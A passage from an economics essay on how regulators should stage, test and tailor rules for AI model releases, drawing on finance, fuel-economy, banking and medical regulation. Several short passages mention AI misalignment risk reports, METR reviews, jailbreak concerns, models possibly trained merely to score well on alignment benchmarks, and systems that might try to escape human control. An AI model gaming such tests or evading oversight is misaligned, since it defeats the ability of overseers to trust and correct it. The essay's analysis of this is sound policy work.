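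Staged release still requires probabilities. The regulator needs an estimate of expected harm to decide whether to require a test, and another to calculate Λ. Without a usable probability, it cannot calculate the right size for the test. It can still see that a test on 25,000 people puts far fewer at risk than a release to a million, at least for harms that grow with the number of users.

### Project Glasswing and the financial sandboxes

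In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as designed to produce information about risks before wider deployment. When they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would deliberately restrict a release to learn about the risks to society. In their model, a developer does this voluntarily only if it expects to suffer enough of the harm itself.

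The later stages followed the theory less closely. In the theory, a regulator uses the test results to decide whether to permit a wider release. Anthropic made that decision itself when it released Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, and the government intervened afterwards with its export directive.

A restricted release to chosen organisations is a poor way to find out whether hostile users could jailbreak a model, which was the officials' worry about Fable. Those organisations have little reason to attack the safeguards unless someone asks them to. Choosing trustworthy users makes a test safer but less informative about misuse. The economic model does not capture this trade-off because all its users are identical. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately look for weaknesses, is a better source of evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues mention it but leave it out of their analysis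 for simplicity.

Finance has a longer record. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it. Cornelli and colleagues, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), found that companies that entered the UK sandbox later raised about 15% more capital than companies that did not. The sandbox companies were also more likely to survive and obtain patents.

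This is useful evidence against the fear that supervised testing stifles new companies. It offers little evidence on whether sandboxes keep harmful products away from the public, since funding, survival and patents all measure companies' success. A financial product also has a fairly clear purpose. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) argues that sandboxes suit specific applications of general-purpose AI but not the underlying models. A regulator can list the mistakes that an AI loan adviser might make and roughly what they would cost, but nobody can do this for a model that people can use for almost anything.

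### Releases that nobody can reverse

Testing a model before deciding whether to approve or withdraw it works only if it can still be withdrawn. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable showed that this is possible for a hosted model. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anyone who has downloaded the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can keep running it. Rebelo raised a similar problem in 2024, noting that withdrawing ChatGPT would not remove the transformer algorithm behind it from the many open-source applications that already used it.

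When a release is irreversible, the two-stage policy of Guerreiro and colleagues becomes a single choice. The regulator should allow the system if its value to users is at least as large as its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. A small first release has no advantage, because the regulator could not act on the results.

The single-choice rule can be too lenient when a safer, reversible form of release exists. Suppose a model is worth $40 million a month but has a 5% chance of a flaw that does $500 million of harm a month. Expected harm is $25 million a month, so the rule allows release. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after one month if the flaw appears, the expected net gain over a year is $433 million. If the developer publishes the weights, a flawed model does harm in all twelve months, and the expected net gain falls to $180 million. Publishing the weights would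 have to create more than $253 million of additional value to be the better choice. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open a "quasi-option value".

Staged release can still help with open models if the developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights later. Publishing the weights then deserves the strictest test, because it cannot be undone. But a national regulator can require this sequence only of developers within its jurisdiction, and people in its country can download weights that foreign companies publish.

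Withdrawal is also incomplete for hosted models. Taking a model offline stops new misuse, but it doesn't recover stolen data or erase a weapon design that someone has already saved. In the economic model, a withdrawn system does no harm in the second period. The more harm continues after withdrawal, the more a hosted release resembles an irreversible one.

A cap on users also fails if the harm begins inside the developer. A thief could steal the weights before release, or a model that the company uses for its own work could damage other people's computers. The model of Guerreiro and colleagues leaves out both dangers, because in it a system with no users does no harm. A limit of 25,000 outside users would not reduce either danger, and it could increase the exposure if the company keeps using a powerful model internally while it waits for approval. The quota of Koh and Sanguanmoo fits this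 case better because it can limit development as well as deployment. But the regulator would then have to set the limit before anyone has tested the finished model, and would need some way to observe work inside the company.

### Precaution and innovation at their best

When the harm from an AI system is unknown, people often argue from one of two principles. The precautionary principle supports acting against a serious threat before the evidence is complete, while the innovation principle supports counting what society loses when rules prevent or delay something new.

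Kaivanto shows that the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are compatible in their moderate forms. The moderate precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and the most extreme one forbids the activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur. The extreme innovation principle is that speculative harms should never hold back concrete benefits. The extreme versions conflict because each treats one kind of mistake as infinitely bad. Under the moderate version of either principle, the regulator weighs the harm of wrongly stopping a good product against the harm of wrongly allowing a bad one.

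Kaivanto compares the two costs as a ratio, each weighted by its probability. For product B, which has a social value of $2 million and a 10% chance of doing $10 million of harm, the ratio is

(0.9 × $2 million) ÷ (0.1 × $8 million) = 2.25.

Without any evidence, the regulator should allow a product when this ratio is above 1 and stop it when the ratio is below 1, which gives the same answer as comparing S with E[h]. With some evidence, a very low ratio justifies stopping the product at once, a very high ratio justifies allowing it at once, and anything in between calls for waiting and monitoring.

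Suppose a weak test scores harmful products, on average, one standard deviation higher than harmless ones. By Kaivanto's formula, the regulator should stop product B if it scores more than 1.3 standard deviations above the harmless average. If the possible harm were $10 billion instead of $10 million, the regulator should stop it at any score higher than 5.8 standard deviations *below* that average. Practically every product would score higher than that, so the test result would make no difference. The best argument for precaution is that waiting for test results is pointless when the possible loss is enormous and the available tests are weak.

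Kaivanto sees sandboxes as a way to move a product into the middle range by limiting how many people use it and for how long. This works only if the limits reduce the possible harm by a larger proportion than the benefit, so that the ratio between them changes. Vetting users or using a better test can change that ratio.

The best case for innovation also starts from the fact that nobody can estimate the harm. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that risk management assumes knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI. Rules cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell favours rules for specific uses, with redress and insurance for people who are harmed. AEI has also compared risk rules for generative AI to the nineteenth-century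 "red flag" laws, some of which required a person to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. It warns that risk rules for AI can sacrifice new benefits, target the wrong harms and change how people behave. OECD's *The PP and innovation* notes that critics accuse the precautionary principle of having a "paralysing effect" on decisions.

Howell's argument is strong for harms that are limited and that a court can trace to a product. A regulator that tried to foresee every bad answer from a chatbot would fail, and compensation can repair much of the damage. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because compensation cannot undo them and the damage may exceed what any developer or insurer can pay. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, and attribute this to the same uncertainty and disagreement about the risks.

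## Can a regulator know enough to set different rules for different models?

A regulator can usually make some estimate of a model's value and risks, even if nobody can foresee every harm. Defenders of uniform rules reply that these estimates are too poor to justify treating models differently.

### The case for one rule

The argument against tailored rules is that they require estimates of V, π and h for each product, which cost money and contain errors. Past a certain level of detail, on this view, the costs and errors outweigh the benefit of fitting the rules more closely to each product, so the legislature should choose one rule, or at most a few.

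The opening claim is a little too strong. If a legislature sets fines equal to the full profit from a product, it needs to know only the product's social value and the distribution of its harm to decide whether the regulator may ban it. A uniform rule also depends on estimates, since choosing one testing period for all models requires some idea of an average model's value and harm. But averages are easier to estimate than the figures for a single model.

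How much work the estimates take depends partly on when officials make them. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when officials work out its content. A law is a rule if they do this before people act and a standard if they do it afterwards. For example, a speed limit is a rule, while a ban on dangerous driving is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but they are easier to apply, and people can adjust their conduct to them in advance.

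Rules written in advance suit situations that come up often. Suppose that working out the right treatment for every kind of model costs $30 million and the results go out of date after a year, while judging a single model when it appears costs $2 million. Individual judgment is cheaper with ten frontier releases a year, at $20 million, but far more expensive with a hundred, at $200 million. Frontier releases are few and varied, which favours individual judgment, although it makes planning harder for developers. This is an argument against writing a detailed statute in advance, but it does not show that officials should treat all models alike.

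Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that the right amount of detail also depends on the cost of information. Suppose that the ideal period of outside testing is spread evenly across models, from 100 to 200 days, and that an error of d days costs society $1,000 × d². An error of 10 days then costs $100,000, and an error of 50 days costs $2.5 million. A single period of 150 days costs an average of $833,000 per model. Two classes, with periods of 125 and 175 days, cut this to $208,000, and four classes cut it to $52,000. Two classes achieve three-quarters of the possible savings from tailoring, so further distinctions can save much less.

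These figures assume that the regulator knows each model's ideal period. The table's last column instead assumes that the regulator's estimates of that period have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 40 days.

| Testing period | Average cost per model, perfect estimates | Average cost per model, 40-day errors |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days for every model | $833,000 | $833,000 |
| 125 or 175 days, in two classes | $208,000 | $738,000 |
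| Equal to the estimate for each model | $0 | $1,600,000 |
| A third of the way from 150 days to the estimate | $360,000 | $548,000 |

With errors this large, setting each model's testing period exactly at its estimate costs almost twice as much as using one period for every model. A regulator that knows how unreliable its estimates are can do better by moving only about a third of the way from the average towards each estimate. It would then require 164 days of testing for a model with an estimate of 190 days. This approach saves $285,000 per model compared with the single period, so it is worthwhile if each estimate costs less than that to produce.

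Errors in a regulator's estimates are therefore an argument against tailoring only if the regulator trusts the estimates too much or spends too much on them. To know how far to trust them, it has to compare past estimates with what happened. It can do this within a few years for common harms such as bad advice or billing errors, but not for catastrophes that have never occurred.

The two classes also do better than the single period, even though the regulator puts 28% of models in the wrong class. Most of those models are near the dividing line, where the mistake makes little difference. Two classes remain better than one period until the regulator's errors reach about 48 days, while following each estimate exactly is better only until they reach about 29 days.

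### What happened with air pollution

Pollution regulators face a similar choice. For much of the air pollution in US emissions trading programmes, the damage depends on where the source is, but the trading rules do not vary with location. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2019) compares those rules with ones that vary with the damage. If the regulator knows everything, varying the rules is always an improvement. But in the large US programme the paper studies, cutting emissions cost more than expected, and the paper shows that uniform trading can then do better than tailored trading. Tailored taxes kept their advantage when costs were not what the regulator expected.

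A simplified example shows how this can happen. One plant does $3 of damage per tonne of pollution and another does $1. Cutting pollution by *a* tonnes costs either plant *ka*²/2 dollars, and the regulator expects *k* to be 1. Under uniform permits, each plant cuts two tonnes. Under tailored permits, the more damaging plant cuts three tonnes and the other cuts one.

| Net gain to society | Costs as expected (k = 1) | Costs three times as high (k = 3) |
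|---|---|---|
| Uniform permits | $4 | −$4 |
| Tailored permits | $5 | −$5 |
| Uniform tax of $2 per tonne | $4 | $1.33 |
| Tailored taxes of $3 and $1 per tonne | $5 | $1.67 |

When costs triple, both permit systems still require the same cuts, and the tailored cuts are more expensive. Under a tax, the plants cut less because their costs are higher.

A fine equal to the harm from an AI model works like the tax, because the regulator doesn't need to know what safety costs the developer. Bans, caps on users and fixed testing periods work more like permits. So a regulator with poor information about developers' costs can tailor payments more safely than fixed limits, as long as developers can afford the payments.

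Taxes still depend on good estimates of damage. If the regulator confused the two plants and taxed the less damaging one at $3, society would gain only $1 at the expected costs, compared with $4 under the uniform tax. Liability avoids this danger because a court can wait to see the actual harm.

### What users gain

Economists have estimated V for the AI industry as a whole. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who accepted each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average payment users would need. People who give up a tool also save its price, so this payment measures consumer surplus.

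The average user's valuation rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying this by twelve and by the number of adult users gives a V of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest figure, $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users grew between March and July, but the average user's valuation fell slightly.

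The total depends heavily on a small group who value AI highly. The median user in March would have given up AI for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation excludes any value above that. If they would need $1,000 on average, the mean rises by $60 a month and V rises by $83 billion, to about $255 billion.

People may also answer a hypothetical question differently from a real offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that losing AI for a year might harm users more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month. Their method leaves out the profits of companies that use AI and any effects on people who don't use it. The estimates are good evidence that V is large and growing, but they could easily be wrong by half.

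### What developers earn

Profit, π, is harder to find. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned $14.2 billion from consumers of generative AI worldwide in 2025. Their profit from American consumers cannot have exceeded that, so the surplus gap for these users was at most 12% of V. The gap may have been much smaller. The same paper cites Nordhaus's finding that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the late twentieth century.

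The $14.2 billion excludes sales to businesses, where the balance between V and π may differ. If a company pays a developer nearly as much as the model saves the company, most of the surplus goes to the developer. A regulator would need separate estimates for these customers, which the consumer survey cannot provide.

Company accounts do not directly report π either. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from a model, spends $4 billion running it and spends $9 billion training its successor. Its accounts show a loss of $3 billion, but the relevant figure for a decision about the current model is the $6 billion the developer would lose by withdrawing it. If the developer sells several models that run in the same data centres, the regulator must also decide how to divide the shared costs. The regulator could demand internal figures, but the developer would still choose many of the accounting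 assumptions behind them.

### How likely a catastrophe is

For common harms, a regulator can count complaints, court cases and security incidents, but many of the available numbers for catastrophes are personal judgments. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen is more concerned about people using AI to hurt others.

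In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. They quote two very different estimates from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He once said that a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. On another occasion, he put the existential threat at more than 50%, with no time limit in the quoted passage.

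Insurance premiums would normally offer an independent estimate of risk, but a regulator cannot rely on them while major insurers are trying to exclude AI liabilities.

Developers know more about their own models, but they tend to describe the risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected as "very unlikely". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in its previous report to "low". That could mean a change from 0.01% to 0.1%, or from 1% to 2%. A regulator cannot compare expected harm with V or S without knowing which.

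The same post notes that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, which affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. So even a developer's verbal rating can be based on a mistaken belief about which safeguards are working.

Outside reviewers have checked some of these judgments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The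 reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI systems that automate AI research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

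METR had much more access for this work, but it could publish only part of what it learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with full legal access could see the redacted evidence, but much of it would still be ambiguous.

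Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against expecting too much from outside audits while there are still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. More auditors would not solve this problem until somebody develops better tests.

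### A break-even calculation

How much the surplus gap matters depends on its size relative to these uncertainties. Suppose AI models give consumers $100 billion a year and developers $20 billion, and the only possible harm is a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the annual probability of catastrophe is q, the expected annual harm is q × $10 trillion.

The consumer-minded regulator allows the models if

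q ≤ $100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1.0%.

The planner allows them if

q ≤ $120 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1.2%.

The two disagree only when the probability is between 1.0% and 1.2%. This is the moderate band, where Figueroa and colleagues say a legislature should forbid precautionary bans.

Changing the estimate of the damage moves the band, but its upper boundary is always S/V times the lower one, or 1.2 times in this example. The band runs from 10% to 12% for a $1 trillion catastrophe and from 0.1% to 0.12% for a $100 trillion catastrophe.

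Forecasts differ by much more than that. The middle half of those that Koh and Sanguanmoo cite spans a factor of about 100. If the forecasts form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a band this narrow contains at most about 2% of them, even at the center of the distribution. If social value is twice consumer surplus (S = 2, V = 1), as in the main numerical examples of Figueroa and colleagues, the maximum rises to about 8%. The band could contain half of the forecasts only if social value were 100 times consumer surplus.

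A regulator could combine the forecasts into a single probability that might fall between 1.0% and 1.2%, but a small change in the method of combining them would push it outside that range. That range also depends on V. Counting the people who refused $500 as wanting $1,000 on average raised the survey's estimate of V by nearly half. The same proportional change would move the lower boundary from 1.0% to about 1.5%, above the original upper boundary of 1.2%.

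Misjudging the probability can also cost society far more than ignoring profit. A regulator that knows the probability but ignores profit costs society at most $20 billion a year, by banning models it should allow. If a regulator counts profit correctly but believes the probability is 0.5% when it is 5%, it allows the models and society loses an average of $380 billion a year ($500 billion of expected harm minus $120 billion of value).

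The surplus gap deserves little weight for catastrophic risks. A legislature would gain more from spending on better tests and forecasts than from measuring developers' profits precisely. The gap matters more for common harms that the regulator can measure to within a few per cent, particularly when the developer keeps most of the value. In those cases, a consumer-minded regulator could make the same mistake repeatedly, and a legislature would have accurate enough figures to prevent it.

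### From the industry to one model

The $100 billion in the example is for a whole industry, but a regulator usually decides about one model. Dividing the industry's value by usage gives a poor estimate for a single model. In the March 2026 survey, 18.7% of respondents used Claude and the average respondent used 2.6 AI products, so Claude accounted for about 7% of all reported uses. That share of the $172 billion would be about $12 billion a year.

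That is far more than users would lose if only Claude disappeared and they could switch to good alternatives. If they kept 90% of the value by switching, they would lose about $1.2 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different tools valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more. They suggest that the average user may see the tools as close substitutes. Specialised users may not, and the survey cannot be used to identify a model that is irreplaceable for a small but important group.

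The losses from withdrawing each model separately therefore add up to much less than the loss from withdrawing all of them at once. A legislature that credited each model with a proportional share of the industry's value would make regulators too reluctant to withdraw any one model. But if it ignored earlier withdrawals, regulators would be too willing to withdraw the remaining models, since the last one on the market has no substitute.

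Another difficulty is that one product name can cover several models. A survey of Claude users, for example, cannot show how much value a new version adds over the previous one. A withdrawal like Fable's could show this, but only after release, and by then another version might have replaced it.

Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to divide among individual models. Hubinger's estimate concerns AI in general over a decade, while a regulator needs to know how much one release adds to the risk. If the industry has a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, splitting that equally among twenty frontier models gives each 0.05%. But the first model with a new dangerous ability might account for nearly all of the risk and later models with the same ability might add very little.

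The break-even probability is also extremely small for a model with good substitutes. If withdrawing the model would cost users $1.2 billion a year, and rivals would earn the profit its developer lost, withdrawal is justified once the model adds more than 0.012 percentage points (about one chance in 8,300) to the annual probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe. No current method can reliably distinguish a model just above that threshold from one just below it.

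### Whether coarse classes would survive

Errors matter less with broad classes than with rules fitted to each model, as the example of testing periods showed. But forecasts of catastrophe are too scattered even for very broad classes. Suppose a law put models with an annual probability of catastrophe between 0.01% and 1% in a middle class. That class spans a factor of 100, as does the middle half of the forecasts. Even for a model in the centre of the class, about half of the forecasters would choose a different class. Averaging their forecasts would help if their errors were independent, but forecasters who rely on the same few experiments may all be wrong in the same direction.

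A legislature could instead define classes by features that officials can measure more reliably, such as a score on a hacking test or whether anyone can download the model. Officials would then misclassify fewer models, though they could still misjudge how much each feature affects harm.

People who disagree about the level of risk may still agree about which model is more dangerous. Suppose an optimist puts the annual risk from two models at 0.001% and 0.01%, while a pessimist puts it at 0.1% and 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both consider the second model ten times as risky. A regulator can use that agreement to justify testing the second model more thoroughly, but not to decide whether either model should be on the market, because that decision depends on how large the risk is.

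Anthropic and METR agreed on the broad category in both reviews. This is some evidence that reviewers who differ on details can still agree on coarse judgments, but it is modest because METR relied largely on Anthropic's own data. They agreed less clearly on whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold, and any system of classes will produce similar disputes about models near a boundary. Putting a model in the wrong class does fairly little harm if crossing the boundary means two more weeks of testing, but if crossing it lets the regulator ban the model without proof, the same mistake could destroy most of the model's value or leave a dangerous model on sale.

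## Gaming, lobbying and cost: what tailored rules did in other industries

In the testing-period example, officials put models in the wrong class because they measured them badly. Developers can also cause such errors on purpose. If a class with lighter rules saves a company money, the company has a reason to change its product, its reports or the law so that the product qualifies. Regulators of cars, banks, medical devices and drugs have faced this problem for decades, with results that range from clear failure to large gains.

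### Why tailored rules might go wrong

Firms can game a rule by changing the feature it depends on without reducing the harm. In the debate after the 2008 financial crisis, supporters of simple rules, such as one borrowing limit for all banks, considered them easier to monitor and "tougher to game" (Kwak, 2012).

Tailored rules also let each firm lobby for its own exception, which the public is less likely to notice than a joint effort by companies to weaken a uniform rule. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012), which records a debate among central bankers and economists, John Taylor called the danger that industry captures its regulator "another very strong reason to seek simplicity". Even a simple rule can be too weak across the whole industry, however. Adam Posen agreed with Taylor but pointed out that bank regulation was lax before the financial crisis because a group of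 senior officials had chosen to make it so.

Haldane and Madouros's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) argues that complex rules often cost too much to apply and rely on models that predict badly, according to the Bank of England's summary. The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without solving any equations. American Banker's *U.K.'s Haldane* reports that Haldane wanted a higher minimum ratio of bank capital to total assets, regardless of risk, and more discretion for bank examiners.

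Posen considered the extra discretion the weakest part of the proposal, because simple rules are supposed to constrain supervisors. Earlier in the debate, Patrick Honohan had pointed out that discretion amounts to a very complex set of unwritten rules, which banks cannot game. But outsiders cannot check unwritten rules. Haldane admitted he did not know exactly what a simplified rulebook would look like. He also said his argument gave great weight to avoiding catastrophes and less to ordinary banking services. It therefore applies better to catastrophic risks from AI than to everyday ones.

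Enforcement is the other concern. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) explain why governments often ban or limit an activity when a tax would be more efficient in theory. In their example, a special tax on Sunday alcohol sales would let the most valuable sales continue, but a shop could record its Sunday sales as Saturday ones, and an inspector would have to search the accounts to prove it. A ban is easier to enforce because anyone walking past can see that the shop is open.

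Suppose an inspector gains $5,000 from proving a violation and spends $3,000 proving it in court, so the ban is worth enforcing. If discovering unpaid tax costs another $4,000, nobody enforces the tax, and the cruder ban may do more good. The tax is the better policy if discovery costs only $1,000, because the inspector then enforces it.

Glaeser and Shleifer compare bans with taxes, not uniform rules with tailored ones, but the same problem arises whenever officials must establish a product's class before they can prove a violation. Anyone can see whether an AI developer has published a test report, which is enough to show a violation if the rule covers every developer. If it covers only developers of "high-risk" models, an official must first prove that a model is high-risk.

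### When the firm controls the measure

Japan's fuel-economy rules show how precisely firms can game a tailored rule. The targets fell in steps as cars got heavier. At 1,520 kg, for example, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre. A manufacturer could get an easier target by adding a little weight to a car just below a step.

Japan's fuel-economy targets loosened in steps as cars got heavier. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) compared the number of new models on sale at each weight from 2001 to 2013 with their estimate of the number without the steps. At 1,520 kg there were 3.75 times as many as expected. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters of models moved too. Overall, the rules made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg.

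Very small cars are a useful comparison because their fuel-economy target barely changed with weight. Most of those that qualified for a new subsidy had improved their fuel economy and become slightly lighter, whereas most larger cars that qualified had become heavier.

Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the safety cost at $1 billion a year, with about 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. The estimate assumes that 10% of cars sold had gained weight, although the study counts models rather than sales.

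But the tailored rule still did better than the simplest uniform one. Ito and Sallee used changes to 675 models to estimate what it costs to alter a car's weight and fuel economy, and then simulated three rules that save the same amount of fuel:

| Rule | Cost per car, basic estimate | Cost per car, allowing for firms' existing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Target depends on weight | $1,843 | $3,975 |
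| One target that every car must meet | $3,590 | $7,272 |
| One target, with trading between firms | $731 | $1,309 |

Under a single target without trading, many cars already comply while others need very expensive improvements. A weight-based target spreads the effort more evenly, which saves more than the extra weight costs. Trading works best because firms that can improve their cars cheaply do more and sell credits to the rest. The simulations assume that no models enter or leave the market and that improving fuel economy is equally difficult for every car. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that trading had a smaller advantage in the published version of the study, where the weight-based rule cost twice as much as a single target with trading.

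Trading works for fuel economy because a litre of fuel saved in one car makes up for a litre wasted in another. It would not work for the worst harms from AI, because a very safe model does not make up for one that helps somebody build a weapon. Where trading is not possible, the Japanese results favour a tailored rule, even if firms game it.

German banks had an easier way to game their rules, because they supplied the risk estimates themselves. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the model-based approach, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and needs less capital for loans it rates as safer. A bank with €8 million of capital can lend €100 million if the requirement is 8%, but €160 million if lower risk estimates reduce the requirement to 5%.

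*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans to study the introduction of this system in Germany. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that the banks with the most to gain did so more. An earlier version of the paper used the system's gradual introduction to show that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often, even though banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk.

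The error was larger where banks gained more from it. An unexpected financial crisis could make good-faith forecasts look too low, but it would not explain this pattern. Large banks also benefited at the expense of small ones. In a research brief, Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study does not test a rule that requires the same capital for every loan. Such a rule would encourage banks to replace safe loans with riskier, more profitable ones. A regulator can instead vary capital requirements using its own risk categories, as the older standardised approach does. The German evidence is mainly an argument against letting firms report their own risk when nobody can easily catch them understating it.

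### A bank that outgrew its rules

Silicon Valley Bank got lighter regulation openly. Its chief executive lobbied to raise the size at which US banks automatically faced the Federal Reserve's stricter rules, telling the Senate in 2015 that mid-sized banks like his did not pose a risk to the financial system. A 2018 law raised that threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories, mostly by size. Over the next two years Silicon Valley Bank tripled its assets to about $211 billion but stayed out of the stricter categories. It failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

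The Federal Reserve published its own review that April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review mainly blamed the bank's managers, and also supervisors who were slow to see the problems and to make the bank fix them. It added that tailoring had lowered standards, made supervision more complex and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. It estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the earlier requirement for liquid assets.

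The conclusions about tailoring are disputed. Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to demand less from banks, but the reviewers found no formal policy to that effect. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that a single member had directed the review without input from the others, and called for an independent review. It is also unclear how much the old rules would have helped. The bank was in trouble because rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds. A stricter liquidity rule would have made it hold more assets that it could sell quickly, but long-term government bonds count toward that requirement.

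The rules and supervisors' attitudes changed at about the same time, so one bank's failure cannot show which mattered more. The failure shows that a regulatory class can go out of date quickly. The bank's size was hard to fake but a poor guide to the risk from its bonds and nervous depositors.

### How much testing different products need

The best evidence for fitting the amount of testing to the product comes from medicine. Coronary stents are small tubes that hold the heart's arteries open. The United States required proof that a stent was safe and effective, while the European Union required proof only of safety, according to Penn LDI's *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*. About 85% of the stents that reached the US market had been through a published clinical trial.

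*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses the difference between the US and European systems to estimate the value of testing stents. Longer trials help doctors learn which stents are good, but they cost manufacturers money and delay new products. Using market data and an economic model of supply, demand and testing, Grennan and Town could not distinguish the US policy from the one that maximised total surplus, but they found that Europe would have gained from more testing. An earlier version of the paper estimated the possible gain at 20% of Europe's surplus. In a summary for an LSE blog, they estimate that the best trials would be at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's old rules required.

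The study cautions against applying its result to other products without care, and it calculates different policies for different assumptions. It shows how to choose a testing period for one kind of product, which is a large part of what a tailored regime has to do, but it does not show that regulators can repeat the exercise for many products, each with its own data. *The FDA and the Regulation of Medical Device Innovation*, a policy brief on the same research, adds that lowering approval standards alone would harm consumers, but that lighter testing before release could bring considerable gains in some circumstances if regulators also monitored products better afterwards.

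Drug regulators have to decide how strong the evidence for a drug must be. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial by luck. A stricter standard lets through fewer useless drugs but also rejects more useful ones, and the harm from rejecting a useful drug depends on the disease.

Suppose that half of the drugs in trials work, and that a working drug scores on average 2.8 standard errors higher than a useless one. The best standard then depends on how bad it is to reject a working drug, compared with approving a useless one:

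| Harm from rejecting a working drug, relative to approving a useless one | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a working drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as bad | 2.4% | 20.5% |
| Equally bad | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Five times as bad | 20.5% | 2.4% |

In this example, the usual 2.5% standard is about right only if approving a useless drug is roughly five times as bad as rejecting one that works. That might be true for a mild illness with good treatments, but probably not for a fatal illness with no treatment.

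*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used US data on the burden of 25 of the most lethal diseases to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against that of rejecting an effective one. In the 2015 version of the paper, the chance of approving an ineffective drug that best balanced these harms was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. Lo also argued against a single standard after a related study of ten cancer trials (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Clinical trial study design*, 2017).

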